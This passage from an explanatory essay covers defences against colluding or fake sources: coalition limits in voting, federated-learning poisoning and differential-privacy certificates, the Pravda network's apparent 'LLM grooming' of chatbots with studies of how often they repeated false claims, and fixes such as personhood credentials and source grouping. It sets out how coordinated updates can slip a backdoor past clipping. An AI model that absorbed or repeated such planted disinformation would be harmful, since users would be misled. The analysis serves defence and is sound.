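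Correlation between honest voters can help a vote resist a coalition or make no difference. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) shows that coalitions of order n / log n still suffice if each voter's opinion depends directly on only a few others and the correlation fades with distance. The result fails when correlation is strong, because the honest voters then almost always form a large majority one way or the other, which a small coalition cannot overturn by changing only its own votes. This protects the majority's answer even when it is wrong, as when copies of one AI model make the same mistake.

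Using several rounds can also improve resistance. *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* proves that for any share c below 1, there are games in which a coalition with that share of the players has influence at most proportional to c. But these games produce a random bit, so a developer can't use them to find out which answer the honest sources believe.

### Colluders who stay within the limit

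In federated learning, many devices train a model together by sending proposed changes, called updates, to a server. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses a system whose server shrinks any update longer than a limit S down to that length. The server then adds up the updates, adds noise and divides by the number of participants, m. Each participant can therefore contribute at most S/m to the average.

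Limiting the size of each update prevents an attacker from multiplying one update by 1,000 to outweigh everyone else, but a group can still send ordinary-looking updates that all point in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 people participate, and honest updates to one parameter vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Thirty colluders each send 0.2, a value that about one honest participant in 44 would exceed by chance. Together they shift the average by 0.006, while random variation among the honest participants typically shifts it by about 0.003.

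The colluders gain more over time. After 100 rounds, their shifts add up to 0.6, while the random shifts partly cancel and reach only about 0.03. Honest updates may start to counteract the change if it harms the model on ordinary data, but a backdoor often doesn't. Lowering S far enough to restrain the colluders would also restrain honest participants with unusual data.

Applying the cap to each user instead of each example solves part of the problem. Suppose a differential privacy guarantee gives each example an ε of 0.05. Someone who poisons 200 examples has a combined ε of 10, so they could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 22,000. If the guarantee instead gives each user an ε of 2 for everything they send, the limit is about 7.4, whether they send 200 examples or 200,000. The drawback is that the noise must hide a user's entire contribution.

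The guarantee also depends on who applies the limit. In Xie and colleagues' example-level systems, participants clip their own gradients and add the noise, so the guarantee relies on them to follow the procedure. In the user-level system, a trusted server does both, and the guarantee holds even if attackers alter their data and software.

It still weakens when users collude, just as VaultGemma's guarantee weakens across several poisoned sequences. Xie and colleagues derive how many malicious users a particular prediction can withstand. Suppose the model's average confidence, over the randomness in training, is p₁ for the leading answer and p₂ for the runner-up. When δ is zero, the answer cannot change as long as the number of malicious users is below

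K = log(p₁/p₂) / (2ε)

With confidences of 90% and 5% and an ε of 0.5, K is 2.9, so the certificate covers two users. Cutting ε to 0.1 would raise K to 14.5 if the confidences stayed the same. But a lower ε requires more noise, which makes the model less certain. If the confidences became 50% and 30%, K would be only 2.6. Xie and colleagues confirmed experimentally that moderate noise strengthens these certificates and too much weakens them.

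### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the sites republish content from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others rather than producing their own. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimates that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day (cited in The Daily Declaration, 2025). The project suspects that the network aims to influence chatbots, a tactic it calls *LLM grooming*. The network's articles could enter a model's training data or appear in the search results that a chatbot reads.

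In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic study, found much lower rates the following month. Its researchers put 13 questions about false claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. 8% cited the Pravda network, but most of those did not endorse what its sites said.

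The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They attribute their own results mainly to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources barely cover. All 34 answers that cited the network responded to questions about narrow or obscure claims. If grooming worked, they argue, citations would also appear in answers to broader questions.

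This argument is weaker than it seems. Only three of the 13 questions were broad, so the comparison rests on 96 answers. Deliberately filling gaps in coverage would also produce the same pattern. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how false stories can spread through fringe websites until they dominate the search results on a neglected subject. The researchers acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, and that their study was small and preliminary.

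Three studies tested different questions. The think tank Demos, whose results appear in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), used claims from a single Russian outlet under EU sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

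| Study | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demos | Five models | About one answer in six supported or strengthened the outlet's claims |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% of answers repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Four AI assistants | Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian |

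The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 5% and 70%. The figures also measure different things. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted citations in answers that were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

The results also challenge both explanations of the 2025 findings. The state-linked sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot account for most of the citations. The citations also did not increase before the election, when a campaign to influence voters might have raised them. The paper mainly attributes the citations to the way assistants select sources in Russian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

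A per-website cap would count the Pravda network as about 150 separate sources. Grouping its sites under one cap would correct that, but in the Latvian study it would have affected only about 1% of hostile-state citations. Grouping also does not add reliable articles where none exist.

### Proving that accounts belong to different people

One way to deter false identities is to make each one expensive. If a platform charged $5 per account, the 100 votes in the majority example would cost $500, which might deter a prankster but not a company with a million-dollar contract at stake. A fee high enough to deter the company would exclude many honest people.

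*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes identity certification by a trusted authority as the only method that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The authority must ensure that each person receives exactly one identity, but Douceur does not explain how. Passport checks would exclude people without passports and could reveal who holds each account. The authority also becomes a highly influential source, because it decides who can vote.

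*Personhood credentials* are meant to reduce the loss of privacy. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Cryptography can give the holder a different pseudonym on each website, so a site can detect a second registration, but sites cannot link the person's accounts to each other. However, someone with credentials from three issuers may be able to register three times on a site that accepts all three. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and thieves can use stolen ones.

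Even perfect identity checks cannot stop real people from coordinating. An employer could ask 100 employees to vote the same way, and all 100 would pass the checks. Still, with identity checks, an attacker must persuade or pay 100 people, which is harder to hide than creating 100 accounts.

### Grouping sources by owner or origin

A developer can give related sources a single shared vote. Grouping sources by owner would count the Pravda network once, if the developer knew who ran it. Grouping them by origin would count an article once no matter how many sites copied it, which also addresses repeated documents in training data.

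Owners can conceal their connection to a site by setting up new companies. The Daily Declaration argues that blocking the network's existing sites is futile because the network keeps growing. The Global Disinformation Index proposes an exclusion list that would expand as researchers link more sites to hostile states. New sites would still have influence until someone identified them, and whoever maintained the list could exclude legitimate critics. Grouping sites by origin is also easier to evade now that a language model can reword an article for each site.

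Both methods can undercount honest sources. Two newspapers with the same owner may investigate a story separately, yet they would share one vote. If 50 newspapers print a news agency's report, treating them as one source is reasonable because they all rely on the same reporting. But the agency, with its thousands of journalists, would then have no more weight than an anonymous blog.

### Discounting sources that agree too often

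When nobody knows who controls the sources, a system can look for suspicious patterns of agreement. *Quadratic funding*, a method for dividing a pool of money among public projects, illustrates the idea. It tops up small donations so that a project's total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. One person who gives $100 adds nothing from the pool, but could obtain the same $9,900 by splitting the donation among 100 false accounts.

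Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version that resists this. The top-up is a sum over pairs of donors, and his version multiplies each pair's part by

M / (M + s)

where M is a constant and s measures how much the two donors' gifts overlap across all projects. If 100 accounts each give $1 to the same ten projects, s is 10 for every pair. With M = 1, each project's top-up falls from $9,900 to $900.

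One hundred nurses who each gave $1 to the same ten health projects would receive the same reduction, even if they had never met and just had similar knowledge and priorities. An attacker can reduce the penalty by using a different set of 100 accounts for each project, which lowers s to 1 and raises each top-up to $4,950.

On factual questions, discounting sources that agree can penalise accurate ones. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time give the same answer to 82% of yes-or-no questions. Two that are each right only 60% of the time agree on 52%. A rule that discounted sources based only on how often they agree would give the less accurate pair more weight.

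A better test is whether sources make the same mistakes, which the developer can check using earlier questions with known answers. Independent sources should rarely share unusual errors, while colluders may share many. But honest people who learned from the same faulty textbook will also share errors, and colluders can pass the test by answering honestly until the one question that matters to them.

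In a single vote, the ballots of 100 colluders look the same as those of 100 honest people who agree. Suppose 100 patients report within a week that a new drug gave them chest pains. A rival manufacturer could have organised the reports, or the drug could be dangerous. Discounting the reports because they agree would weaken the warning if the drug really were dangerous.
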